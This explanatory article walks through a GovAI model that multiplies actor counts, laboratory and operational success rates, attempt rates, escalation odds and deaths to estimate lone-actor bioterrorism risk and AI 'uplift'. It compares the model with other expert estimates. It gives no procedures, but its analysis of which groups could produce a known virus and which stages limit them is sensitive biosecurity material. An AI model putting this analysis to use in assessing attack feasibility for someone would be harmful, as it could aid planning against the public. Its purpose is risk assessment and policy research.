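# How uncertain counts of capable people and their success rates shape estimates of bioterrorism risk

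## The risk model and its six inputs

Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a disease-causing agent to harm people. It has been very rare, and no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so researchers have to estimate the risk from separate inputs: how many people have the training to try, how many of them would succeed in a laboratory, how many would also get past the obstacles outside it, how often anyone makes the attempt, and how many people would die. Multiplying these inputs gives an expected number of deaths per year. Some inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten and others by a factor of a hundred, which makes the estimate uncertain too.

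These estimates have drawn more attention as AI systems have become better at biology. The fullest public attempt is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. Righetti starts by asking how much more likely an epidemic becomes if an AI system does well on a test of dangerous biological skill. AI developers' own tests don't answer this question.

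### From a test score to a level of risk

Several AI companies test whether their systems could help someone do biological work of concern. In some tests, developers compare the system's answers to a set of questions with those of practising virologists. In others, judges grade attack plans that people wrote with the system's help, or novices work in a laboratory with and without it. Researchers call the increase in a person's chance of success from using the system "uplift".

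Suppose a trial finds that AI help lets ten more out of every hundred science graduates produce a known virus. That uplift is large, but the added risk to the public also depends on things that no laboratory trial measures, such as the number of graduates in the world, the share whom suppliers or the police would stop, and above all the number who want to kill thousands of strangers. If attempts are a tenth as common as an analyst assumed, the same trial result implies a tenth of the added risk.

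The test also differs somewhat from ordinary use. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) saw a growing gap between what developers can demonstrate about a system's performance and what the system does in practice. They added that uplift is hard to measure because biological data are uncertain and laboratory work involves hands-on knowledge.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a survey of methods, observes that many attempts to quantify AI risk only measure capabilities on benchmarks. It also quotes a simple way to go further, which is to multiply the chance that a capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse does harm. Righetti's model is a longer calculation of the same type that starts with a number of people and ends with a number of deaths.

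Biology lacks a record to check the chain against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with computer security, where a panel of experts can consult decades of breach reports and catalogues of known vulnerabilities. A biosecurity panel has to reason about attacks that have not happened, so most of the numbers below are judgements, informed by data to varying degrees.

### Who and what the model covers

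Righetti restricts the model to what he calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". The attackers are one to five people who intend harm and act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, though they may share its ideology. Ted Kaczynski, the American who mailed bombs for years on his own, would fit this definition, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo would not, because more than five of its members worked on its weapons. In the model, an epidemic is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, as COVID-19 and the 2009 swine flu both did.

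Righetti restricts the model to diseases that spread from person to person because they can kill on a scale that most other biological attacks cannot reach. He restricts it to very small groups because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to change the outcome. His estimate excludes state programmes, larger organisations and agents that do not spread from person to person, so he suggests reading his results as a lower bound on the biological risk from future AI systems. Because help should make the greatest proportional difference to very small groups, a large ratio between risk with AI and risk without it would not necessarily apply to better-equipped groups.

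### The equation

The model multiplies six quantities:

A × L × O × R × E × D = expected deaths per year

A is the actor count, the number of people who have the stated training and enough money to make an attempt. L, the laboratory success rate, is the share of them who could produce a known virus, given equipment and no interference. L does not cover whether that virus would spread well. Righetti separately estimates how long people keep trying before they give up and includes that estimate in L.

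O, the operational success rate, is the share of people able to succeed in the laboratory who would also overcome obstacles outside it, such as detection. The condition matters because people who can do the laboratory work are probably more capable than average in other ways too. R, the attempt rate, is the share of capable people who try to cause an epidemic in a given year. Righetti calls this the radicalization rate and counts roughly a month of effort as an attempt. E, the escalation probability, is the chance that a release causes an epidemic as defined above. D, damages, is the number of deaths if it does.

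A × L × O is the number of people who could carry an attack through if they chose to. Multiplying by R, measured in attempts per person per year, gives successful releases per year. E converts those releases into epidemics per year, and D converts epidemics into deaths. For events this rare, a rate of 0.01 a year is practically the same as a 1% chance in a given year.

Because training makes such a difference, Righetti runs the first four steps separately for three groups and adds the results. The groups are people with a biology doctorate that involved laboratory ("wet-lab") work, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The table gives his point values for the baseline, the estimated risk without the AI capability in question. The last three rows were calculated by hand by multiplying those values and do not come from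 his report.

| | Unit | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor count (A) | people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success rate (L) | share | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success rate (O) | share | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempt rate (R) | per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Escalation probability (E) | chance per release | 20% | 20% | 20% |
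| Damages (D) | deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Capable people (A × L × O) | people | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Successful releases (× R) | chance per year | 0.60% | 0.20% | 0.07% |
| Epidemics (× E) | chance per year | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% |

Of the 150,000 people with doctorates, 20% could produce a known virus, which leaves 30,000. Of those, 67% would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, leaving 20,100. At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, this group accounts for about 0.006 successful releases a year, or a yearly chance of about 0.6%. The other two groups bring the total to about 0.9% a year, or one release every 115 years or so. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.17%.

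About 70% of that risk comes from people with doctorates, who make up fewer than one in a thousand of those in the table. The two larger groups contain most of the capable people, but Righetti estimates that their members try far less often.

His report is not consistent about all of these values. The table above follows its executive summary. More detailed tables further on put O at 26% for the two groups without doctorates, and one of them puts L at 0.05% for everyone else. With those lower values the number of capable people drops from about 152,000 to 98,000, which is nearer to the 89,000 that Righetti reports, yet the chance of an epidemic only slips from 0.17% to 0.16%. The doctorates dominate the risk, so a correction to the other groups hardly shows. (A reader who goes to the original should also know that it labels the O row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The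 numbers in the row are success rates.)

### Averages, ranges and simulation

A single multiplication hides how unsure the inputs are. The standard remedy is easier to see in a case with no biology in it.

Suppose a landlord wants to budget for a burst pipe. She thinks the chance in any one year is about 1 in 50, though it could be as low as 1 in 100 or as high as 1 in 25. Five of her neighbours have had bills of £200, £400, £500, £900 and £8,000. The median (the middle value) is £500, but the mean (the total divided by five) is £2,000 because of the one very large bill. If she budgets with the median, she will set aside £10 a year (£500 ÷ 50) and eventually run short. The mean gives £40 a year, which is her expected cost, the probability-weighted average. In nearly every year she will pay nothing, and in a year when a pipe bursts she will pay much more than £40.

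Her figure of 1 in 50 was itself a guess, so she can use Monte Carlo simulation to see how uncertain the result is. A computer picks a chance at random from her range and a bill at random from the list, multiplies them, and records the answer, repeating this thousands of times. The answers are then sorted from lowest to highest, and the middle one is the median. Cutting off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% leaves the 90% credible interval, the range in which the estimator thinks the true value lies with 90% probability. It is called "credible" because it expresses a degree of belief, which is mostly what the estimate is based on. The more familiar confidence interval describes how a procedure would perform over repeated samples of data.

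The landlord's range for the chance of a leak runs from half her best guess to twice her best guess. When a quantity is uncertain by a factor like this, analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve. The best guess is then as likely to be too high by a factor of two as too low by a factor of two, and the distribution has a long tail of large values. Righetti often assumes this shape, but fits inputs that are shares or probabilities to a beta distribution, which cannot exceed 100%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses much the same method for cyberattacks. It starts with a baseline, estimates what AI adds as ranges, and combines them in a simulation.

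### What the baseline comes to

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations and estimated a baseline chance of an epidemic of 0.15% a year, with a 90% credible interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. The hand multiplication gives a result close to his central figure. He also estimated 2,000 deaths a year, with an interval from 146 to 35,000. The upper bound is 70 times the lower bound for the chance of an epidemic, and about 240 times the lower bound for deaths.

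The hand multiplication agrees less well here. A 0.17% chance of 2.5 million deaths works out to about 4,300 deaths a year, more than double his figure of 2,000. The likely reason is that his figure is a median of the simulated results. He calls it a median beside a chart, though elsewhere he writes "expected deaths".

Any of these yearly death figures, such as 2,000, is an average over many years, almost all of which would have no deaths from bioterrorism. At 0.15% a year, we would expect one or two bioterrorist epidemics in a thousand years, each of which might kill anywhere from tens of thousands of people to ten million or more. The chance of a century without one is about 86%, so even several quiet decades are almost no evidence against the estimate. A yearly average is useful for comparing this danger with others when money is short. Righetti uses it that way and judges the baseline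 risk to be well below other public health priorities.

In the full PDF of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI systems reach certain capabilities, but GovAI's web summary of the paper has it rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The PDF gives the lower figures as the outside reviewers' median answer. The 0.15% and 1.0% figures are the ones to use because the PDF includes the calculations behind them.

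### Where the inputs come from

Each input draws on more than one source. Righetti read the literature and case studies of past plots, and he interviewed specialists in virology, biosafety and national security. Where there was no direct historical evidence, he used comparison classes, which are similar events that happen often enough to count. For example, he considered how often Americans have tried to kill their president when estimating the attempt rate. He grades the evidence as high for the actor count and for damages, medium for operational success, and low for the remaining three. These grades matter when reading the table, where a census-based headcount and a guess about human intentions look equally reliable.

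The largest body of outside opinion is a 2025 survey by Bridget Williams and colleagues, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.) The respondents were 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, and then how that chance would change under thirteen hypothetical advances in AI and under various safeguards. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

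The median expert in the survey put the baseline at 0.3% a year, twice Righetti's 0.15%, but the two figures measure different things. The survey counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, ten times his threshold, which should make its estimate lower. It also counted every human cause, including laboratory accidents, which should make its estimate higher. We don't know how far these differences cancel, so we can say only that the two estimates are of similar size. The survey is not fully independent of Righetti's estimate, because he used its answers on individual inputs as some of the evidence for his own values, giving more weight to some answers than to others. He writes that he did not know the survey's overall median when he made his estimate.

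The second, smaller group consisted of eleven reviewers whom Righetti paid to examine the model itself between March and April 2025. Six were subject-matter experts, whom he recruited by convenience but chose partly for their differing published views. The other five were superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute recommended based on the quality of their answers in the earlier survey. The experts received $1,000 and the superforecasters $400 for a suggested five hours of work. Each reviewer read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and then gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for every input and every group. An interactive version of the model showed what those answers implied, and the reviewers could depart from that result in a final "all things considered" estimate. They then saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

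The eleven reviewers' median baseline was 0.1% a year, with an interval from 0.01% to 1%, and 2,000 deaths a year, with an interval from 100 to 68,000. This is close to Righetti's own result, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviewers had not seen his numbers and arguments. He acknowledges that showing them his work made them better informed but risked anchoring them to his view. Sharing answers can have a similar effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later exercise built around a laboratory trial, in which risk forecasts moved into a notably narrower range after respondents had seen both the trial's results and each other's forecasts. It is hard to tell which of the two caused the narrowing. Even with a common draft to read, some pairs of Righetti's reviewers gave ranges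 for the same input that did not overlap.

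## How many people have relevant training

The actor count, A, seems to be the most reliable number in the model because governments publish figures on how many people graduate in each subject. Righetti starts with the United States, where the records are good, and multiplies four quantities: the number of people who gain the relevant education each year, the number of past graduating classes still worth counting, the share of people who could pay for an attempt, and a factor that scales the American total up to the world.

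| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per year, US | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| Effective number of yearly classes | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share with enough money | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| World total as a multiple of the US | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Product of the four rows | 87,000 | 23 million | 192 million |
| Final estimate of A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
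| 90% credible interval | 40,000–400,000 | 10–40 million | 100–400 million |

The row of products is a hand calculation from the rounded values above it. The top row is based mostly on official records, and the three rows below it depend much more on judgement.

### From American graduates to a world total

Righetti counts doctorates using the US National Science Foundation's survey of new PhDs, and the result depends on which fields he judges to involve the right kind of laboratory work. The survey changed its list of fields in 2021. From the old list he picks fourteen narrower fields, from biochemistry to toxicology, in which 3,600 people earned doctorates in 2019. From the new list he picks two broad fields, and the count for 2022 is 2,600. The total number of biology doctorates rose slightly between those years, so the drop comes from how the fields were sorted.

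The number of STEM bachelor's graduates needs less interpretation because it comes from official counts of degrees, about a fifth of which are in STEM subjects. The 4 million for everyone else is roughly the number of Americans of any given working age.

People who graduated decades ago still have their degrees, so the next step adds up past graduating classes. A working life from 20 to 64 covers 45 of them. But in the late 1970s, universities produced only 35–40% as many scientists a year as they do today. Allowing for that growth reduces 45 classes of PhDs to the equivalent of 29 present-day ones. Skills also go out of date, and no dataset measures how fast. The experts Righetti consulted were unsure how to put a number on it, so he assumed that a class of PhDs loses between 0.5% and 5% of its relevance for each year since graduation. That assumption cuts the 29 classes by almost half,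 to 16, with a range from about 8 to 24.

To estimate what share of people could afford the equipment, Righetti starts with its cost, which he puts between $10,000 and $100,000, with $30,000 as his best guess. He judges that about three-quarters of Americans have enough disposable wealth to cover the lower figure and about half to cover the higher one, and settles on 60%. Graduates tend to be richer than average, which would raise the share to 70%. But recent graduates make up much of the group, terrorists tend to be young, and young people have less money, which would lower it to 45%. He gives the age adjustment twice the weight of the education adjustment and gets 53% in his appendix, which appears as 60% in the main table.

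His data on terrorists' ages come from 476 US citizens who joined foreign terrorist organisations. He gives these data only about half weight, because Kaczynski and the main suspect in the 2001 US letter attacks were between 35 and 55 when they acted. For everyone else, the main table uses a share of 30%, but the appendix uses 45%. The higher share would raise that group from 192 million to about 290 million, still inside his range.

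The last step, scaling the US count up to the world, leaves the most room for disagreement. The world has about 25 times as many people as the United States, but far less than 25 times as many with a science degree and $30,000 to spend. Righetti collects several proxies for the multiplier. It would be at least 2 based on America's share of research spending, 3 based on its share of virology doctorates, 5 based on its share of the world's listed universities, and 11 based on its share of STEM graduates. He settles on 3.5 for both groups of graduates.

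The choice matters most for the STEM group. Leaving out China and India, which have most of the STEM graduates in Righetti's source, reduces the multiplier from 11 to 3.6. A multiplier of 11 would put 72 million people in the group, far above the 40 million at the top of his range. Righetti regards 11 as an overestimate because it ignores the money requirement. That seems right, but the true figure then depends on how many Chinese and Indian graduates could afford an attempt, which none of his proxies measures directly.

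The four steps give a little under 100,000 PhDs. Righetti raised this to 150,000 after comparing it with private work by a biosecurity consulting firm, which used other data, such as the number of journal articles published in different countries. He has redacted the comparison, so readers can't check this increase of about 50% in the group that accounts for most of the baseline risk.

The ranges also involve some judgement. For PhDs, multiplying the lowest values at every step gives about 5,000 people, and multiplying the highest gives about 530,000. Righetti's calculated range is much narrower, from 20,000 to 200,000, because four separate estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. He then raised this range to 40,000–400,000 along with the central figure. For STEM graduates, he narrowed the calculated range of 5–50 million to 10–40 million.

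### What counts as relevant

The model uses degrees as a proxy for who could do the work. Some people with a relevant doctorate haven't worked in a laboratory for years, and some technicians who work in one every day don't have a doctorate. Righetti's PhD group includes people who would still have to learn some of the skills through practice, so he gives the group a lower laboratory success rate. Another analyst might count only people who already have the skills and give them a high rate. Either approach can work, as long as the success rate and the headcount describe the same group.

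Suppose that 10,000 people in the world have done closely similar work and that 80% of them would succeed in the laboratory. That makes 8,000 capable people. Now suppose we widen the definition of relevant training to include 90,000 science graduates with no such experience, who succeed 1% of the time, the rate that Righetti gives for people with STEM bachelor's degrees. The headcount rises tenfold to 100,000 and the average success rate falls from 80% to 8.9%, but the number of capable people rises by just 11%, to 8,900.

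An analyst who mixed the two definitions, taking the wide headcount from one source and the high success rate from another, would get 80,000 capable people, nine times too many. The opposite mistake, combining the narrow headcount of 10,000 with the low success rate of 8.9%, would give 890.

For the same reason, a simulation shouldn't vary A and L independently. Some of the uncertainty about A is factual, such as how many doctorates other countries award, but some is about whom to count, and that choice also affects L. If the PhD group numbers 400,000 because it includes many people who trained decades ago, their average success rate is unlikely to be high. A simulation that draws the two numbers separately will sometimes pair 400,000 people with a success rate of 50%, the top of Righetti's range for PhDs, which gives 200,000 capable people. It will also sometimes pair 40,000 people with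 5%, the bottom of the range, which gives 2,000. Where the uncertainty is about the definition, neither extreme is realistic and the true range is narrower.

A wider definition changes the estimate of how many people are capable when success rates fall more slowly than the headcount rises. In Righetti's figures, STEM graduates outnumber PhDs by more than 130 to one and succeed about a twentieth as often, so about seven times as many of them could do the laboratory work. His own estimates of capable people, which use full ranges rather than single values, are 33,000 PhDs, 250,000 STEM graduates and 130,000 others. He includes people who would nearly all fail today because a small rise in the success rate of such a large group would add many capable people.

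### Other counts of capable people

Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has offered several counts in testimony to the US Congress. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021), he began with OECD records showing that more than two million people had earned a doctorate in the life sciences or bioengineering over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had any of the relevant laboratory training and that one in twenty of those were practised enough to produce a known virus, which leaves just over 5,000 people. He added that there might be a similar number of capable technicians and students, which would roughly double the total.

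Both shares of one in twenty are assumptions, which Esvelt presented as cautious. Raising either to one in ten would double the estimate to 10,000.

In Senate testimony the following year, which Righetti cites, Esvelt used a different method. He said that American universities award 125 doctorates in virology a year, a third of the world total, and that at least four times as many people with degrees in related fields have similar skills. He counted 20 years of graduates. If the American share is also a third in the related fields, 500 American graduates a year over 20 years implies 30,000 people worldwide, or 37,500 with the virologists included. These totals, calculated by hand from his inputs, are at least six times his figure of a year earlier for much the same set of people. Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, referred only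 to "thousands of skilled individuals".

It would be a mistake to compare any of these figures with Righetti's 150,000. Esvelt counts people who already have the skills, so his number corresponds to A × L. The matching figure for Righetti's PhDs is 33,000, with a range from 4,000 to 100,000. The 2022 inputs give a total very close to that, and the 2021 figure is near the bottom of the range. What looked like a large disagreement is mostly a difference in definition. (Righetti makes this point in a footnote, but describes his own figure of about 3,000 relevant American PhDs a year as "notably lower" than Esvelt's 500. It is six times higher.)

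The agreement between the two estimates shouldn't count for too much, though. Righetti excludes about 40% of people for lack of money, while Esvelt excludes nobody on that basis because he thinks an upper-middle-class salary would be enough in most developed countries. Righetti also used Esvelt's figure for virology doctorates as one of his proxies for the world multiplier, so the estimates share some evidence.

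Esvelt's 2021 testimony can also be used to check that multiplier. He reported 25 new American doctorates a day in the life sciences and bioengineering, or about 9,100 a year. Two million worldwide over 30 years is about 67,000 a year, roughly seven times the American number. That ratio is double Righetti's 3.5. Differences in wealth between countries may explain part of the gap, because Righetti wants to count only people who could afford an attempt. A multiplier of seven would raise the calculated number of PhDs to about 175,000, well within his range.

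Esvelt's count was also conditional. He said that, as far as anyone knew, no actors had access to a credible pandemic weapon, because nobody had identified a virus that would reliably cause a new pandemic. The thousands of people he counted would have access only once such a virus was identified. In Righetti's model, that condition affects the escalation probability, E, not the actor count.

### Capability on a continuous scale

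All of these counts require deciding who belongs to a group and who doesn't. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) instead place every actor on a single scale of power, with amateur biologists towards the bottom and governments towards the top, and ask which part of the scale an attack would most likely come from.

Their model assumes that the number of actors follows a power law, so multiplying the level of power by a given factor always divides the number of actors by some other fixed factor. For example, if one actor in a hundred has ten times the power of the rest, then one in ten thousand has a hundred times the power. The model also assumes that an actor's chance of success at each stage of an attack follows an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors almost always fail, very strong ones almost always succeed, and a little extra power makes a large difference for those in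 the middle.

An actor has to get through every stage. If the stages are independent and equally hard, the chance of completing all of them is the chance of completing one, raised to the power of the number of stages. In symbols, with N(x) for the number of actors at power x, s(x) for their chance at each stage and n for the number of stages:

successful actors at power x = N(x) × s(x)ⁿ

N(x) falls and s(x)ⁿ rises as power increases. The likely perpetrator has the level of power at which the product N(x)s(x)ⁿ is largest. The table shows this with made-up numbers for three levels of power, assuming that everybody tries.

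| Number of stages | 1,000,000 weak actors, 5% chance per stage | 10,000 middling actors, 30% chance per stage | 100 powerful actors, 90% chance per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.02 succeed | 7 succeed | 53 succeed |
| 3 | 125 succeed | 270 succeed | 73 succeed |
| 2 | 2,500 succeed | 900 succeed | 81 succeed |

With six stages, the powerful actors account for 88% of the successes, although they make up about one in ten thousand of the population. A 5% chance of success at each stage is a small handicap when there is one stage but a severe one when there are six. With three stages, the middling group has the most successes. With two, the weak actors produce more than 70% of the successes because there are so many of them.

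Easier stages have the same effect as fewer stages. If help raised the weak actors' chance at each of six stages from 5% to 20%, their chance of completing all six would rise 4,096-fold, and the expected number who succeed would go from 0.02 to 64. The powerful actors have much less to gain because their chance at each stage is already high. Even if they never failed, their successes would rise only from 53 to 100.

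*Who Should We Fear More* describes the same pattern in general terms. Its model implies that a highly powered actor is probably behind any event that occurs, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary stages falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source. When the stages differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an actor most. Suppose weak actors have a 90% chance of passing each of five stages and a one-in-a-million chance of passing the sixth. Making the first five certain would multiply their successes by only 1.7.

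This approach avoids the question of who has relevant training, but it requires inputs that are harder to find. Nobody publishes a count of actors by power, as universities do for the doctorates they award, so the steepness of the power law and the shape of the S-curve must be assumed. The advantage of powerful actors across a long chain of stages also depends on treating the stages as independent. If ability at one stage carries over to the next, as Righetti assumes between L and O, the model will underestimate weak actors.

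The result fits reasonably well with Righetti's. His model has only two success rates, L and O, so it is a short chain, and most of the capable people in it come from the two groups without doctorates. In a long chain, most of the danger would come from the governments and large organisations that he leaves out.

### Whether one step outweighs the rest

*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) starts from the finding about the hardest stage. Montague, a scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that this stage is so much harder than the others that we learn little about the worst risks by counting people with laboratory training.

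Montague's argument concerns new agents that could cause a global catastrophe. Whether such an agent spreads depends mainly on the population and surroundings it enters, so its designer can't predict this from the design alone and has to test it. Technologies improve through repeated rounds of design and testing, so developers would have to repeat these slow, expensive tests after every change. Montague estimates that this stage is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. He concludes that lone actors and very small groups could not manage it, and that governments mostly have easier ways to make war. That leaves mid-sized organisations that want to do harm and have enough members to pay for the work. In his view, security services should therefore concentrate on detecting a few large programmes, and governments should worry less about controlling what many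 individuals can obtain.

Montague misreports the paper he is answering. He writes that Sandberg and Nelson found weak actors, taken as a class, to be "the bulk of the danger". In their abstract, they conclude that the likely perpetrator is a highly powered actor, and that weaker actors become the more likely perpetrators only as the number of stages falls. Montague correctly reports, though, their warning that a single, much harder stage could change the result. His argument therefore extends their model more than it refutes it, since an extremely hard stage shifts the danger further towards the powerful actors they already considered most likely.

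His estimate of the barrier's size is also open to doubt. He supports it with reasoning about how organisms spread rather than measurements, and it isn't clear what "a million times harder" would mean in money, time or chance of success. His argument that a barrier exists is more convincing than the number. Esvelt, who disagrees with him on related matters, also thought that small groups probably couldn't identify a suitable virus on their own.

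Even if Montague is right, his objection only partly applies to Righetti's estimate, which models known viruses and includes epidemics far smaller than the global catastrophes that concern Montague. Montague accepts that known agents are dangerous, but expects existing vaccines, tests and medical experience to limit the harm. If they do, E and D in Righetti's model would be lower, but his count of 150,000 PhDs would not change.

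## Laboratory success rates

The laboratory success rate, L, is the share of people in the headcount who would succeed if they tried. Most would fail. L is harder to estimate than the headcount because nobody keeps records of it. For people with a STEM bachelor's degree, Righetti estimates L at 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 4%. In a group of 20 million, that range gives between 20,000 and 800,000 capable people.

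### What counts as success

Success means producing a working, infectious copy of the virus. Assuming they have the equipment and nobody interferes, people can try as often as they like, for as long as they are willing to continue. Righetti sets a limit of two years, because a science graduate who kept going for longer could have earned a doctorate in that time and would belong in a different group.

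The experts Righetti interviewed mostly agreed on which viruses are harder to make, but not on how much harder. One thought that typical viruses of concern were ten times harder than an easy, mostly harmless one, while another thought the difficulty was similar. Righetti imagines a non-expert with a 50% chance of making an easy virus and a 0.05% chance of making a very hard one. The success rate, L, would then vary by a factor of 1,000 depending on which virus the analyst had in mind. He bases his estimate on a virus of intermediate difficulty and widens his range to allow for other choices.

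### How long people keep trying

Somebody who gives up after six weeks has a much worse chance than somebody who practises for a year, so L depends on how many people there are of each kind. Righetti describes this with a simple curve. Among people who put in at least a month of effort, which is what he counts as an attempt:

share still trying after t months = t⁻ᵏ

His best guess for k is 1, which means that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. He estimates that about 32% are still trying after three months, 16% after six, 8% after twelve and 4% after twenty-four. His range for k is 0.5 to 1.55, so the share after a year could be as low as 2% or as high as 30%.

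Very little data exists on how long would-be bioterrorists persist, so Righetti looks at other plots and at ordinary life. Rose Hadshar, who did much of this research for him, read case studies of past plots and estimated how long each had taken to prepare.

| Share still going after | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | over 46% | over 38% | over 23% |
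| 14 lone-attacker plots, mostly with explosives | over 67% | over 33% | over 7% |
| Surveyed experts, median | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| Surveyed superforecasters, median | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| Participants in dieting trials | under 71% | under 44% | no figure |
| Righetti's curve | 32% | 16% | 8% |

The figures for plots are minimums because police ended many plots before the plotters lost interest. Case studies also bias the figures upward, because they rarely include people who lose interest after a month. At three months, Righetti's curve is lower than every other row, but this makes little difference to L today because so few novices could succeed within that time. His main text gives the survey's three-month figure as about 35%, but his appendix gives 50%.

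Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also estimated how likely people were to succeed after each length of effort. For STEM graduates, the median estimates were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. We combine these into one rate by multiplying the share of people who stop in each period by the success rate for that length of effort, then adding the results. The table shows this calculation using Righetti's curve, assuming that nobody succeeds in less than three months.

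| When the person stops | Share of people | Success rate | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13 points |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28 points |
| After 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56 points |
| Everyone | 100% | | 0.97% |

The total is very close to Righetti's 1%. About one in twelve people who start last a year or more, but they account for 58% of the successes. Righetti's calculation gives 63%, and 85% for everyone who lasts at least six months. Between three months and twelve, the number of people still trying falls by three-quarters, but their chance of success rises almost ninefold.

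If we keep the same success rates, L is 0.4% at the low end of Righetti's range for persistence and 2.6% at the high end. So experts who agreed completely about how hard the work is could still disagree about L by a factor of six over persistence alone.

If AI made everyone twice as fast, novices would achieve in three months what now takes six. But if those who last a year or more still succeeded 7% of the time, L would rise only from about 1% to 1.7%. Righetti concludes that AI would have to make a large difference within the first three to six months, before most people give up.

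### Estimates from experts and from error rates

Righetti found only one explicit estimate of L in the earlier literature. It comes from *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse* (2024), by Rose and colleagues, who relied on 12 independent experts. Righetti compares this estimate with the survey and with error rates in other kinds of skilled work.

| | Novices or STEM graduates | Highly skilled people or PhDs |
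|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' 12 experts | 0–5% | 55–75% |
| Survey, allowing for persistence | about 1% | about 11% |
| Error rates in other work | about 0.02% | about 13% |
| Righetti's final estimate | 1% (0.1–4%) | 20% (5–50%) |

The figures for novices are compatible, partly because a range of 0–5% fits almost any low estimate. The figures for skilled people differ more, but "highly skilled" probably describes someone who can already do the work, which isn't true of everyone in Righetti's PhD group. The survey figure of 11% also includes everyone who would give up early. If Rose and colleagues' experts were thinking only of people who keep trying, both figures could be right.

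The medians of 1% and 11% come from survey estimates that differed by several factors of ten. Many respondents did agree that PhDs were more than ten times as likely to succeed as STEM graduates, at least with less than six months of effort.

For the comparison with error rates, Righetti counted about 70 routine actions in a laboratory procedure and rounded up to 100. As in Sandberg and Nelson's chain of stages, one failure ruins the whole attempt, so the chance of success is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. A standard method for assessing human error in industry puts the error rate for practised, routine tasks at 2%, which gives a 13% chance of success (0.98¹⁰⁰). Righetti assumes that the error rate for novices is four times as high, at 8%, which gives a 0.02% chance (0.92¹⁰⁰).

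These results depend heavily on the assumptions. With 70 actions, as in the original count, the experts' chance of success rises to 24%, and the novices' chance rises about twelvefold, to 0.3%. Righetti's other comparisons give experts a chance of between 9%, based on complex industrial tasks, and 97%, based on accidents among glider pilots. The glider comparison gives novices an 85% chance.

The calculation also assumes that novices never correct a mistake. If they noticed every error and could repeat the action once, with the same 8% chance of getting it wrong, their error rate per action would fall to 0.64%. Their chance of completing all 100 actions would rise from 0.02% to 53%. Real novices would miss many of their errors, and some errors only show up at the end, but the method is a weak check if changing this one assumption can move the result that far. Righetti describes the method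 as highly uncertain and adds that treating the steps as independent biases the result downwards.

His final estimate of 20% for PhDs is between the survey's figure and the 12 experts' figure, and his 1% for STEM graduates matches the survey's. He doesn't use a formula to weigh the sources. The estimates of L therefore depend mainly on expert opinion, and the experts disagree about how much of the work a person can learn alone.

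### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Those who think L is low argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Written instructions often fail the first time in a new laboratory, and somebody has to notice the problem, find the cause and know what to change. The biologist Erika DeBenedictis compares this to making meringues from a recipe written for someone else's kitchen.

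In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failure of many weapons programmes in the 1980s and 1990s to a lack of tacit knowledge. Danzig and colleagues (2012) suggested the same explanation for one of Aum Shinrikyo's failures, and noted that a skilled researcher had needed six months of practice in a leading laboratory to learn the procedure. When Esvelt told the US Senate that a large number of people had the skills to produce viruses, the virologist Angela Rasmussen, who had spent half her doctorate trying to get a single virus to work, replied that far fewer people did.

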